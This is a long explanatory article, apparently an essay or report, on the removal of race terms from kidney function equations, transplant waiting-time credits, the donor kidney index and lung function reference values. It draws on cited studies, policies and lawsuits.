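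Hsu and colleagues also replaced race with the percentage of African ancestry in each person's DNA. The resulting equation did as well as the one with race. Each gave 42% of Black participants an estimate within 10% of their measured GFR, compared with 31% for an equation that used neither. As the researchers acknowledge, ancestry could stand in for diet, income or anything else that differs between the groups, because median African ancestry was 82.6% among Black participants and 0.2% among everyone else. The result therefore doesn't establish that the cause is genetic. Results from abroad are also evidence against a fixed biological constant. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in Ghana and South Africa, and of Europeans of African descent, in which equations with the race term performed poorly.

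### Whether the 2009 equation was biased

Early in 2021, a different analysis of the same American cohort seemed to settle the case for removing the race term. The 2009 equation overestimated GFR in Black participants whose measured GFR was below 45, and removing the multiplier reduced the error. If that was right, the race term made kidney disease look milder than it was in the patients who most needed treatment.

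*Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the result and found that it had little to do with race. Among participants with a measured GFR below 45, the equation overestimated GFR by 4.0 in Black participants and by 3.2 in everyone else. Above 45, it underestimated GFR in both groups. A well-calibrated estimate varies less than the quantity it estimates, so it tends to be too high for people at the bottom of the range and too low for people at the top.

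A doctor, however, sees the estimate and has to infer the true value. When Hsu and colleagues grouped patients by estimate, those below 45 had estimates that were too low by 0.7 for Black participants and by 1.1 for others. In that range the 2009 equation was close to calibrated within each group, and removing the race term would have undone that calibration.

### The 2021 refit

By then some hospitals had deleted the multiplier anyway, which gives Black patients the result that the 2009 equation gives everyone else. The CKD-EPI group compared this shortcut with a second way to remove race. It fitted the equation again to the same 8,254 people, 31.5% of them Black, without a race variable:

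eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

with α now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the 2009 equation estimates kidney function at 20.6 if his record lists him as Black and 17.8 if it does not. The 2021 equation gives 19.2 in both cases. Patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so a Black man with this result qualifies only under the new equation, while a white man qualifies under both. But a white man of the same age with a creatinine of 3.3 goes from 19.1 to 20.6, and now has to wait until his kidneys get worse to qualify.

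The group then tested the equations on 4,050 people from twelve other studies, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error for Black and non-Black participants, in the usual eGFR units, and the differential bias, which is the gap between the two errors. It also includes equations that use cystatin C, a different blood marker.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Differential bias |
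|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, 2021 refit | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| Both markers, 2012, with race term | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
| Both markers, 2021 refit | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

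The old equation did have a bias in these data. It overestimated Black participants' kidney function by 3.7, which suggests that 1.159 was too large, as the 12.8% that Hsu and colleagues found also does. (When the group adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the error moved to the non-Black participants, but the gap stayed the same.)

Removing race more than doubled the gap, from 3.2 to 7.6, and Black participants' estimates went from too high to too low relative to everyone else's. If those typical errors hold at a measured GFR of 60, a Black patient will get an estimate of about 56 and a white patient about 64. An eGFR below 60 is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease, so only the Black patient would meet it.

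Refitting the equation without race did not change the gap in error between Black and non-Black patients that deleting the race term had opened. Any equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex must give the same estimate to two people who match on all three. If true kidney function differs on average between Black and non-Black people who match, the equation can only shift error from one group to the other. Deletion puts nearly all of the error on Black patients, while the refit splits it almost evenly. The CKD-EPI group confirmed this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, which changed each group's error but not the gap between the groups.

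Still, none of these errors is large compared with the uncertainty in any one patient's estimate. With the 2021 equation, about 13% of estimates in each group missed the measured value by more than 30%. The refit made the groups more equal by this measure. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for others. Given the same data, a hospital could prefer the 2021 equation if it is concerned about large individual errors, or the 2009 equation if it is concerned about systematic differences between groups.

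### A better blood test

Cystatin C is a protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys filter. Its level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues found that cystatin C differed by only 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants with the same measured GFR. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex had a median error of about 0.3 in both groups, and adding race or ancestry did not improve it.

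Cystatin C alone is no more precise than creatinine for individual patients, because factors other than kidney function also affect its level. The two markers work better together, since their errors partly cancel. With the combined 2021 equation, 90.5% of Black participants and 90.8% of others got an estimate within 30% of the measured value. The gap in median error between the two groups falls to 3.0, because the combined equation depends much less on creatinine, whose exponent above κ drops from −1.200 to −0.544. When the combined equation includes a race term, the multiplier is only 1.080.

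Relying on creatinine forces a choice between a race term and a wider gap between groups. A second blood test removes most of this problem and makes the estimate more accurate for everyone, which is the strongest argument for reform in the kidney case. But the second test costs more, laboratories have had trouble standardising it, and many clinics can't order it routinely.

### Why the task force chose the refit

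The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up their joint task force in 2020. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the task force narrowed 26 ways of estimating GFR to five and judged these on six attributes: whether laboratories could run the test, how hard the change would be, how diverse the original data were, how well the estimates matched measured GFR, what would happen to care and research, and whether the approach served patients.

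They recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt the 2021 creatinine equation. Their reasons were that it left out race, any laboratory could start using it right away, its accuracy was acceptable, and its consequences did "not disproportionately affect any one group". They also called for much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm estimates in people with or at risk of kidney disease.

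The claim about consequences holds when the refit is compared with deleting the race term, which produces an error of 7.1 for Black patients and leaves everyone else's estimate unchanged. It is harder to defend against the 2009 equation, which had the smaller gap. But the task force had set out to reassess race as an input, and it counted leaving race out as a reason to choose an equation, apart from statistical error. Four of its members had helped develop the refit, which gave the task force unusually good knowledge of the options but also meant that some members were judging their own work.

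Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the old formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. That overstates how well they worked, given the gap of 3.2, but he is right that the new creatinine equation does worse on this test. Supporters of the change point out that Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, so a formula that raised their GFR estimates looked perverse. The higher rate doesn't show whether an individual estimate is accurate, but it does make a missed diagnosis more harmful, which is a reason to prefer underestimating GFR to overestimating it.

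Five years later, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (October 2026) described adoption of the change across American health systems as uneven.

### Who gains or loses a diagnosis

According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, simply deleting the race term from the equation would have put 981,038 more Black adults below an eGFR of 60, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Among Black patients of the veterans' health system, who are older on average, the share would have risen from 15.5% to 26.3%.

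The refit has about half that effect on Black adults and a much larger, opposite effect on everyone else. The CKD-EPI group applied its equations to a national health survey from 1999–2002 and scaled the results to the 2019 population. The number of Black adults with an estimated GFR below 60 rose from 2.08 million to 2.72 million. The number of other adults below 60 fell from 14.75 million to 11.34 million, so about five of them left the category for every Black adult who entered it. Williams quotes a larger projection, in which 5.51 million non-Black adults lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Most of the people the reform reclassifies are not Black, although it is usually discussed as a change for Black patients.

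A lower kidney function score can help or harm a patient, depending on how the doctor uses it. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* lists possible gains for Black patients from removing the race term, including earlier referral to a kidney specialist, eligibility for the transplant list and insurance cover for kidney disease education. Some patients already waiting for a transplant later had lost time restored. The paper also warns that a patient with a lower score may no longer qualify to donate a kidney to a relative, or may be refused a scan because the imaging drug is unsafe for weak kidneys.

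Errors in either direction can also affect drug treatment. When eGFR gets too low, doctors stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, and reduce the dose of many antibiotics and cancer drugs. A Black patient whose estimate is 3.6 too low may lose a useful drug or get too little of it, and may fall short of the minimum eGFR for a clinical trial. A white patient whose estimate is 3.9 too high may get too much of a drug, or find out late that their kidneys are failing. All these figures and lists come from applying thresholds to estimates, so they show whose category changes but not who ends up healthier.

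### Europe's different course

Europe had less reason to adopt an equation fitted to American data, though the 2024 international guidelines recommend leaving race out of the calculation. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam from the HELIUS study. Mean eGFR fell from 103 to 92 among African Surinamese participants and from 104 to 93 among Ghanaians. It rose from 102 to 104 among people of Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan and South Asian Surinamese origin. Still, the two equations gave the same result on whether a participant had chronic kidney disease in about 99% of cases or more, and the researchers concluded that doctors could use them interchangeably.

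That conclusion is too strong. The participants had a mean age of 44 and mostly healthy kidneys, so even a large change in eGFR seldom moved them across a threshold. The definition of kidney disease also included protein in the urine, which does not depend on any equation. Raised urinary protein, found in 2,284 participants, must account for nearly all of the 2,335 cases of kidney disease under the 2009 equation. The number of people with an eGFR below 60 did rise, from 56 to 97 among African Surinamese participants and from 32 to 67 among Ghanaians. HELIUS did not measure GFR, so its data can't establish which equation was more accurate.

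In a British study, *Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups*, Gama, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compared five race-free creatinine equations against measured GFRs from 15,879 adults at eleven sites. The 2021 equation was the least accurate. It overestimated GFR by 13.3 on average, and only 70.1% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value, below the international guideline target of at least 80%. Two equations developed in Europe did much better. The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) equation overestimated GFR by 5.1, with 83.6% of estimates within 30%, and the revised Lund-Malmö equation, from Sweden, overestimated it by 1.4, with 86.0% within 30%.

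| Mean overestimate of GFR | White (9,885) | Black (840) | South Asian (891) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, no race term | 10.1 | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| 2021 equation | 13.4 | 7.9 | 17.7 |
| EKFC | 5.2 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Revised Lund-Malmö | 1.5 | −2.6 | 5.7 |

For Black patients in Britain, the 2009 equation overestimated GFR even without its race term, so multiplying the results by 1.159 would have made them less accurate. This fits the reports from Ghana and South Africa. But the difference between groups that led to the race term also appeared in Britain. After adjustment for age, sex, weight relative to height and other factors, the 2021 equation's overestimate of GFR was 6.6 lower in Black patients than in white patients, close to the American gap of 7.6.

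In the United States, the 2021 equation reduced the error that removing the race term had caused in Black patients, but it raised everyone else's scores. The change makes little sense for a country like Britain, where the 2009 equation without a race term already overestimated kidney function in every group. Switching to the 2021 equation there added about 3 points to each group's overestimate.

Estimates were least accurate for South Asian patients. Only 58.3% of their estimates from the 2021 equation were within 30% of the measured value, and no equation reached 80%. The American debate over a Black/non-Black variable did not address this problem, since both versions of the equation treat South Asian and white patients alike. Gama and colleagues suggest that body composition, diet or ancestry may be responsible but could not test this. The EKFC equation relies on European reference values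 for creatinine, and new data from northern India suggest that healthy people there have lower creatinine levels. Separate reference values might improve the estimates, but choosing them by ethnicity would amount to a new race term.

These patients were not typical, because cancer and blood disease clinics had referred 62% of them. Many patients at such clinics have lost muscle and so make less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look better than they are. Among patients from kidney clinics, the 2021 equation overestimated kidney function by 8.4 and just passed the guideline standard, with 81.3% of estimates within 30% of the measured value. The Lund-Malmö equation was still more accurate, with 91.3% of estimates in that range.

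The errors matter for treatment. Dapagliflozin, a drug that protects the kidneys, is for patients with a GFR between 25 and 75. Of the 6,586 people whose measured GFR was in that range, the 2021 equation put 52.1% above it and the Lund-Malmö equation put 29.4% above it.

### Drug doses

American pharmacists mostly use another formula to set doses. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, from 1976, estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

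clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × Scr) × 0.85 [if female]

In June 2026 five American pharmacy organisations agreed to replace the Cockcroft-Gault equation with the 2021 equation for adults. Their consensus statement, published by the National Kidney Foundation (2026), gives several reasons. The old formula was based on only 249 men. Laboratories have since standardised their creatinine tests, which lowered the average reading by 12%, so the formula now gives higher clearances than it did in the studies used to set many drug doses. Pharmacists also disagree about which body weight to enter, and some replace a low creatinine value with a higher one, which the evidence does not support. In recent studies, the 2021 equation predicted more accurately how fast patients clear vancomycin and several other antibiotics.

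For drug dosing, eGFR needs to be adjusted for the patient's body surface area, because it is scaled to a standard 1.73 square metres and a larger person clears more of a drug. For a patient with a reported eGFR of 50 and a body surface area of 2.1 square metres, the adjusted figure is 50 × 2.1 ÷ 1.73, or about 61 millilitres a minute.

Cockcroft-Gault has no race term, although the National Kidney Foundation (2026) presented its replacement as a move to race-free dosing, and the foundation's chief medical officer said the change avoids the biases of sorting people into two racial categories. The case for replacing it rests on accuracy and consistency, and would be just as strong if no kidney equation had ever included race. The new formula also brings its own gap between groups into dosing, though Cockcroft-Gault, which also relies on creatinine, may well have a similar one.

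In July the National Kidney Foundation (2026) launched a national group to help hospitals make the switch. The hardest cases will be drugs whose effective dose is close to the toxic one, as with much chemotherapy. The consensus statement allows exceptions for ongoing trials of such drugs when the protocol requires another method. The British results suggest that caution is also needed outside those trials. In patients from cancer and blood disease clinics, the 2021 equation overestimated GFR by 14.7 on average, and an overestimate leads to too high a dose. Gama and colleagues did not test Cockcroft-Gault, which can also be inaccurate in patients who have lost muscle, so their study does not support keeping it. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Chemotherapy Dosing With eGFR* (McGovern, 2026) reports a panel of pharmacists' advice to compare the results of different equations, settle the dose with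 the whole care team, and watch for patients whose estimates are especially likely to be wrong.

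## Transplant waiting time and the donor kidney index

Patients in the United States wait three to five years on average for a kidney transplant, and far longer in some parts of the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The time a patient has already waited counts heavily in deciding who gets the next suitable kidney from a deceased donor. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules, and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, runs the network under a federal contract.

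Howell's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (2023), written for the network, defines the start of an adult's waiting time as the earliest of three dates: the day a hospital registers the patient, if eGFR is already 20 or below; the day eGFR falls to 20, if that happens after registration; or the day regular dialysis began. Time before registration counts only if the patient was on dialysis. A patient whose eGFR reached 20 two years before registration, but who had not started dialysis, got no waiting time for those two years.

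The race term could delay the start of a Black patient's waiting time by years because kidney function often declines slowly. When a Black patient's score from the 2009 equation is 23.2, the same equation without its multiplier of 1.159 gives 20. The score with the multiplier takes another 1.6 years to reach 20 if it falls by 2 points a year, or 3.2 years if it falls by 1 point a year. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached 20 sooner without the race term. This was certain to happen because removing the multiplier always lowers a Black patient's score. Whether the earlier date is the right one depends on how accurate the 2009 equation was.

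### The two policies

On 27 July 2022 the network barred hospitals from using any eGFR formula with a race variable for transplant purposes. The ban applied only from then on, so Black candidates already on the list kept the later waiting-time start dates that the race-based formulas had given them.

A week later the network's committees proposed a way to correct those dates. They planned to make it voluntary because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. Public commenters overwhelmingly supported making it compulsory, and the committees did so (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*). The board approved the change unanimously on 5 December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists, notify candidates, apply for the credits and attest that they had finished.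 The committees also considered making each hospital submit the names of the Black candidates it had found eligible and ineligible. That would have required another round of public comment, so they required only the attestation.

To get a patient credit for earlier waiting time, a hospital has to find an old test result that is above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it, such as 22 and 19. Waiting time then starts on the date of that test, even if the patient registered years later.

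The size of the credit depends on which race-free formula the hospital uses. Many old laboratory reports printed two scores, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and hospitals could use the second as proof. On reports that used the 2009 equation, the second score is the result without the race multiplier. The 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.5 had an official score of 20.6. Removing the multiplier lowers his score by 2.8 points, to 17.8, while the 2021 refit lowers it by 1.4, to 19.2. Near the threshold, a credit based on removing the multiplier is therefore worth roughly twice as much time.

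### What changed on the waiting list

The clearest sign that the 2022 ban made a difference is the change in how Black candidates qualified for waiting time. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. Among Black patients joining the list, the share whose waiting time started with dialysis fell from 63% to 52%, and the share qualifying on a laboratory value at registration rose from 35% to 46%. The share of Black transplant recipients who received a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

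Later outcomes are harder to interpret, because they improved for other groups too:

| Group | Transplant within a year of listing, before → after | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% → 26.9% | 5.14 → 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% → 21.8% | 6.35 → 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% → 23.9% | 5.81 → 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% → 21.3% | 5.01 → 4.47 |

The transplant column counts only kidneys from deceased donors. Asian candidates' chances of a transplant rose as much as Black candidates' did, though neither policy was meant to help Asian candidates. Deaths fell less among Black candidates (17%) than among white (19%) or Hispanic candidates (29%), so the policies probably don't explain the fall. Li also warns that the second policy began halfway through the first year after the ban, which makes the two policies' effects hard to separate.

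### Whether the credits led to more transplants

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main study of the credits in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the results. The data covered 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. Hospitals obtained credits for 21,119 candidates, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. That total works out to a mean of about 2.4 years, which is higher than the median because a few people gained a great deal (the largest credit was 21.2 years).

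The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in transplant rates before a policy with the trend after it and estimates the jump between them. Black candidates' rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). Among all other candidates the interval ran from −1.8 to 0.7, so there was no clear change. (HCPLive prints the estimate itself as 0.6, but only −0.6 fits that interval.)

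The comparison with other candidates is the strongest part of the design, because a general increase in transplants in 2023 should have raised everyone's rate. The baseline is weaker. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the data begin in January 2022, so the earlier trend rests on only twelve months, and the ban on race-based scores came in the middle of them. The credits also arrived gradually. By July 2023 hospitals had completed 6,103, and only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had attested that they were done. The 5.3 is good evidence of a real rise, but the model's sharp step in January 2023 is a simplification.

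The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the credited patients received a kidney during the study period. Many of them would have reached the front of the queue anyway, so this figure isn't the number of transplants the policy caused.

Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, took the findings to suggest that the policy "did not harm individuals of other races", but the data are compatible with some harm. There are about 2.2 candidates of other races for every Black candidate, so a loss spread among them is hard to detect. If every extra kidney for a Black patient would otherwise have gone to one of them, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval excludes a fall that large but allows one of 1.8.

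After the jump, Black candidates' transplant rate fell each month by 0.10 per 1,000 listings. The total fall over the thirty months to June 2025 was 3.0, more than half of the initial gain. But the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so Black candidates seem to have kept their gain relative to everyone else. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, explains the flattening as the result of the policy repaying a historical debt, which "has now been restored". The effect of a one-off credit should fade as the people who received it get their transplants.

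### Who missed out

Most Black candidates received no waiting-time credit, which surprised Khazanchi. Some had no earlier kidney test because they had never seen a kidney doctor before their kidneys failed. Others may have been tested, but their hospital couldn't find the results.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) examined Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, where the network had listed 274 Black candidates for review. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. Another 104 had no qualifying result in the hospital's records. By the time staff reached the remaining 61, 26 had left the list, 26 had already had a transplant and nine had died. Other single centres have reported success rates of 26% and 54%.

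Patients who gained time differed from the rest in their paperwork, but not significantly in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation. Staff were more likely to gain time for a patient when they could use the eGFR from the day of listing, and less likely when they had only blood tests taken during dialysis. Patients with kidney disease have blood tests in emergency departments, family doctors' offices and commercial laboratories, and a transplant centre often can't see those results. Obayemi and colleagues propose paying staff to help patients find them. This would help some of the 104, but it's impossible to say how many, because some may never have had a test in the narrow range where the race term made a difference.

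### A remedy for Black candidates only

Shortly after deciding that race should not be used to estimate kidney function, the network told hospitals to use recorded race to decide which patients' waiting time to correct.

One defence of this is that only Black patients had the multiplier applied to their scores, so a rule that didn't mention race, such as "recalculate every old score without the multiplier", would have picked out the same people. The network also took no waiting time away from non-Black candidates, although the 2021 refit raises their scores and would have given some of them a later start.

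The defence works for the scores, but the waiting-time credit went further. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both had an eGFR of 19 without the race term in December 2020, began dialysis in December 2022 and registered soon afterwards. The white patient's waiting time starts when dialysis began, while the Black patient's now starts two years earlier, because the credit counts time before registration. No one else can get that time on the basis of an eGFR.

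Several doctors objected to this in the comments on OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022). Christopher Johnson argued that the eGFR formula has little to do with why patients of every background reach the list only after starting dialysis. The reasons he gave included poor access to care, other illnesses and patients' own reluctance. Paul Morrissey thought the race term had clearly harmed only a small group, patients whom a hospital had already evaluated but was holding back until their eGFR fell to 20, and he wanted the credit limited to them.

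Supporters replied that the race term could cause a late referral. The Black patient's report in December 2020 showed a result of 22, and a doctor who sees 22 has less reason to call a transplant centre than one who sees 19. Bhavna Chopra added that over 90% of African American referrals come after dialysis has begun, so Morrissey's limit would exclude nearly all of these patients. After hearing both arguments, the committees included dialysis patients if an old test result had crossed the threshold.

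The committees' rule is generous to the patients it reaches, because it credits them as if a hospital would have registered them on the day they scored 20, which happens to few patients of any race. In the American cohort that Hsu and colleagues studied, Black patients with low scores on the 2009 equation had measured kidney function close to those scores. If that holds near 20, many credited patients had somewhat better kidney function on their new starting date than white patients have on theirs. But the rule misses patients who lost waiting time because of the race term and can't prove it, or who died before anyone looked. A hospital can't work out when each patient would have registered under a different formula, so any workable rule would have given some people too much credit and others too little.

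Some commenters suggested eventually giving everyone credit for late referral. That would end the difference between the two patients in the example, but it would also favor people with regular doctors and complete records. The Chicago figures suggest that much would depend on the records.

### The lawsuits

In April 2023 Anthony Randall, a Black man who had waited more than five years for a kidney, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. *Man sues UNOS, Cedars-Sinai over alleged racial bias in transplant priority*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts the class he wanted to represent at 27,500 Black patients. By October 2024 UNOS faced at least ten suits over the race-based formula, according to *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024).

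A federal judge let Randall's discrimination claims proceed in March 2024, according to the legal database midpage's summary of the ruling (2024). She rejected the argument that he had sued too late, but dismissed his request for an order against UNOS because he had since received a kidney. In February 2026, Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported that she was considering whether to certify the class.

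Courts elsewhere have divided over whether the federal ban on race discrimination in federally assisted programmes covers UNOS. In Tennessee, Dexter Welch sued after his hospital found a 2011 test that earned him 2,417 days of credit, more than six and a half years. His federal claim against UNOS failed because the judge held that the government pays UNOS for a service and does not assist it, according to midpage (2025). The judge let Welch's federal discrimination claim against the hospital and his discrimination claims under state law proceed, but rejected his claim that the hospital had breached a fiduciary duty to him. A year later, a Georgia judge let a Black veteran's federal claim against UNOS go ahead, according to *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

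In September 2026 UNOS asked a court to end a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. According to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, the plaintiffs argue that UNOS encouraged hospitals to use the race-based adjustment. The claim of silence is literally correct. OPTN's *Workgroup to examine use of race-based adjustment to kidney calculation*, a notice from before the 2022 ban, states that the network's policy did not specify any formula. But the network set the threshold of 20 when laboratories routinely applied the multiplier, and the ban showed that it could forbid race-based scores. The plaintiffs still have to show that this amounts to discrimination, which is harder than showing that the network could have acted sooner.

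### The donor index

Race also affected how the network rated donor kidneys. The Kidney Donor Risk Index (KDRI), published in 2009, estimates the risk that a deceased donor's kidney will fail after transplant, relative to a reference kidney. Its inputs include the donor's age, size, creatinine, medical history and race. The network converts the result into a percentile, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI). A kidney with a KDPI of 85% has a higher estimated risk than 85% of the kidneys recovered in a recent year.

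The index multiplied the risk by e^0.179, or about 1.20, if the donor was Black. High blood pressure added 0.126 to the same exponent and diabetes added 0.130, so race raised the risk more than either disease did. Each year of age between 18 and 50 added 0.0128. A 30-year-old Black donor's kidney got the same rating as that of an otherwise identical 44-year-old white donor. A worse rating makes surgeons and patients more likely to turn a kidney down. Vyas and colleagues worried that this would reduce the supply for Black patients in particular, who are more likely than others to receive kidneys from Black donors.

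The index included a race term because kidneys from Black donors had failed sooner on average. The APOL1 gene probably explains much of the difference. About 13% of Black Americans carry two copies of its risk variants, and kidneys from donors with two copies tend to fail earlier. If those kidneys accounted for the whole 20% average excess in the failure rate, they would fail at about 2.5 times the usual rate (0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 2.5 ≈ 1.2), and the other 87% would carry no extra risk. The race term would then overstate the risk for most kidneys from Black donors and understate it for the rest.

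A genetic test could identify kidneys with two APOL1 risk variants, but the result has to arrive within hours, before the organ deteriorates. It would also reveal something about the health of the donor's relatives. In October 2024 the network switched to a version of the index refitted without race or hepatitis C, and did not add APOL1. Most kidneys from Black donors now get a fairer rating. The old index already underestimated the risk of the minority with two risk variants, and the new one rates them as safer still. A surgeon who accepts one of these kidneys usually won't know that it has the variants.

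## Lung function reference values

In kidney care, a genetic test or a second blood marker could replace a race term, but lung testing has no equivalent. Its race term changes the reference value, which nobody can observe in a sick patient because it is the volume the lungs would have had without the illness.

### How a breath becomes a score

In a spirometry test, the patient breathes in as deeply as possible and blows hard into a mouthpiece. The machine records the forced vital capacity (FVC), which is the total volume of air blown out, and the forced expiratory volume in one second (FEV1), which is the volume blown out in the first second. Narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), slow the air and lower the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. Small or stiff lungs lower both volumes but leave the ratio roughly normal. The ratio varies little between racial groups,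 so the dispute is mostly about the volumes.

Taller people have larger lungs, and adults lose volume as they age, so laboratories compare the measured volume with the one a reference equation expects. They report the comparison in two ways:

percent predicted = 100 × measured ÷ expected

z-score = (measured − expected) ÷ standard deviation among healthy people

The lower limit of normal is the volume that only 5% of the healthy reference group fall below, a z-score of −1.645, so one healthy person in twenty gets an abnormal result. The current equations correct the z-score for skewed distributions.

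Suppose a Black patient has an FEV1 of 2.7 litres. If a white reference equation gives an expected value of 4.0 litres, the result is 68% of predicted. If a Black reference equation gives 3.4 litres, the result is 79%. The averaged reference that the main lung societies now recommend gives about 3.8 litres, which makes the result 72%.

Those differences matter where a rule sets a cut-off. The American firefighting standard disqualifies anyone whose FEV1 is below 70% of predicted. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives a 30% disability rating for an FEV1 of 56–70% of predicted and a 10% rating for 71–80%. With the white reference, this patient can't be a firefighter but would get the larger payment as a veteran. With either of the other two references, his FEV1 is just above both cut-offs, so he wouldn't be disqualified from firefighting but would get the smaller payment.

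*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), the official statement of the American Thoracic Society, gives the example of a 40-year-old man who is six feet tall. The white equation predicts an FEV1 of 4.50 litres, with a lower limit of normal of 3.56. The Black equation predicts 3.84 litres, with a lower limit of 2.95. A result of 3.50 litres is therefore abnormal by the white equation and normal by the Black one. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 30% of healthy Black men of his age and height would fall below the white limit, compared with 5% below the Black limit. The disagreement is about whether those men have early lung damage or just smaller lungs.

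### How race entered the reference values

John Hutchinson, a physician who worked for a British life insurer, published the first large set of spirometer readings in 1846. He grouped the 2,130 people he measured by occupation and social status, not by race. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, then used the device and claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people. After the American Civil War, the astronomer Benjamin Gould reported lung capacities 4–12% lower in Black Union soldiers than in white ones. Bhakta and colleagues point out that he ignored the formerly enslaved soldiers' poorer food, more crowded camps and higher rates of tuberculosis. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, cited smaller lungs as proof that Black people were biologically inferior. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller replied that conditions in crowded cities were damaging Black people's lungs.

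The modern correction dates from 1974, when Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill studied asbestos workers in Louisiana and proposed raising Black workers' results by 13.2% before comparing them with the white standard. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, quote the researchers' admission that social or economic factors might have contributed to the difference. Rossiter and Weill thought these factors were probably unimportant because other studies kept finding the same large difference. This argument was weak because Black people's social disadvantage was just as consistent. Rossiter and Weill also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity a man needed to reach a standard level of exercise, which weakened the case for using the correction to judge fitness for work.

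Four years later the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a 15% adjustment in its rules for workers exposed to cotton dust. It said it wanted to interpret Black workers' tests "without inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices". Without the adjustment, more Black applicants would have failed the test and been turned down for the job. OSHA acknowledged that other data suggested a difference of only 8%. Too large an adjustment would also make it easier to miss dust damage in Black workers who were hired.

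Clinics were slower to adopt race terms. A 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, cited by Adibi and Sadatsafavi, found that 53% made no ethnic correction. The correction became routine after 1999, when researchers published separate equations for white, African American and Mexican American people from a national health survey. The American and European lung societies recommended race-specific equations in 2005.

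In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research network, published reference equations (GLI-2012) based on data from 74,187 healthy people. The equations had separate versions for white, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, plus an average of the four for everyone else. All the data for the African American version came from the United States, and at some study sites the investigators assigned a single race to every participant. The GLI counted Mexican Americans as white because their lung function did not differ significantly from that of white people.

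### One equation for everyone

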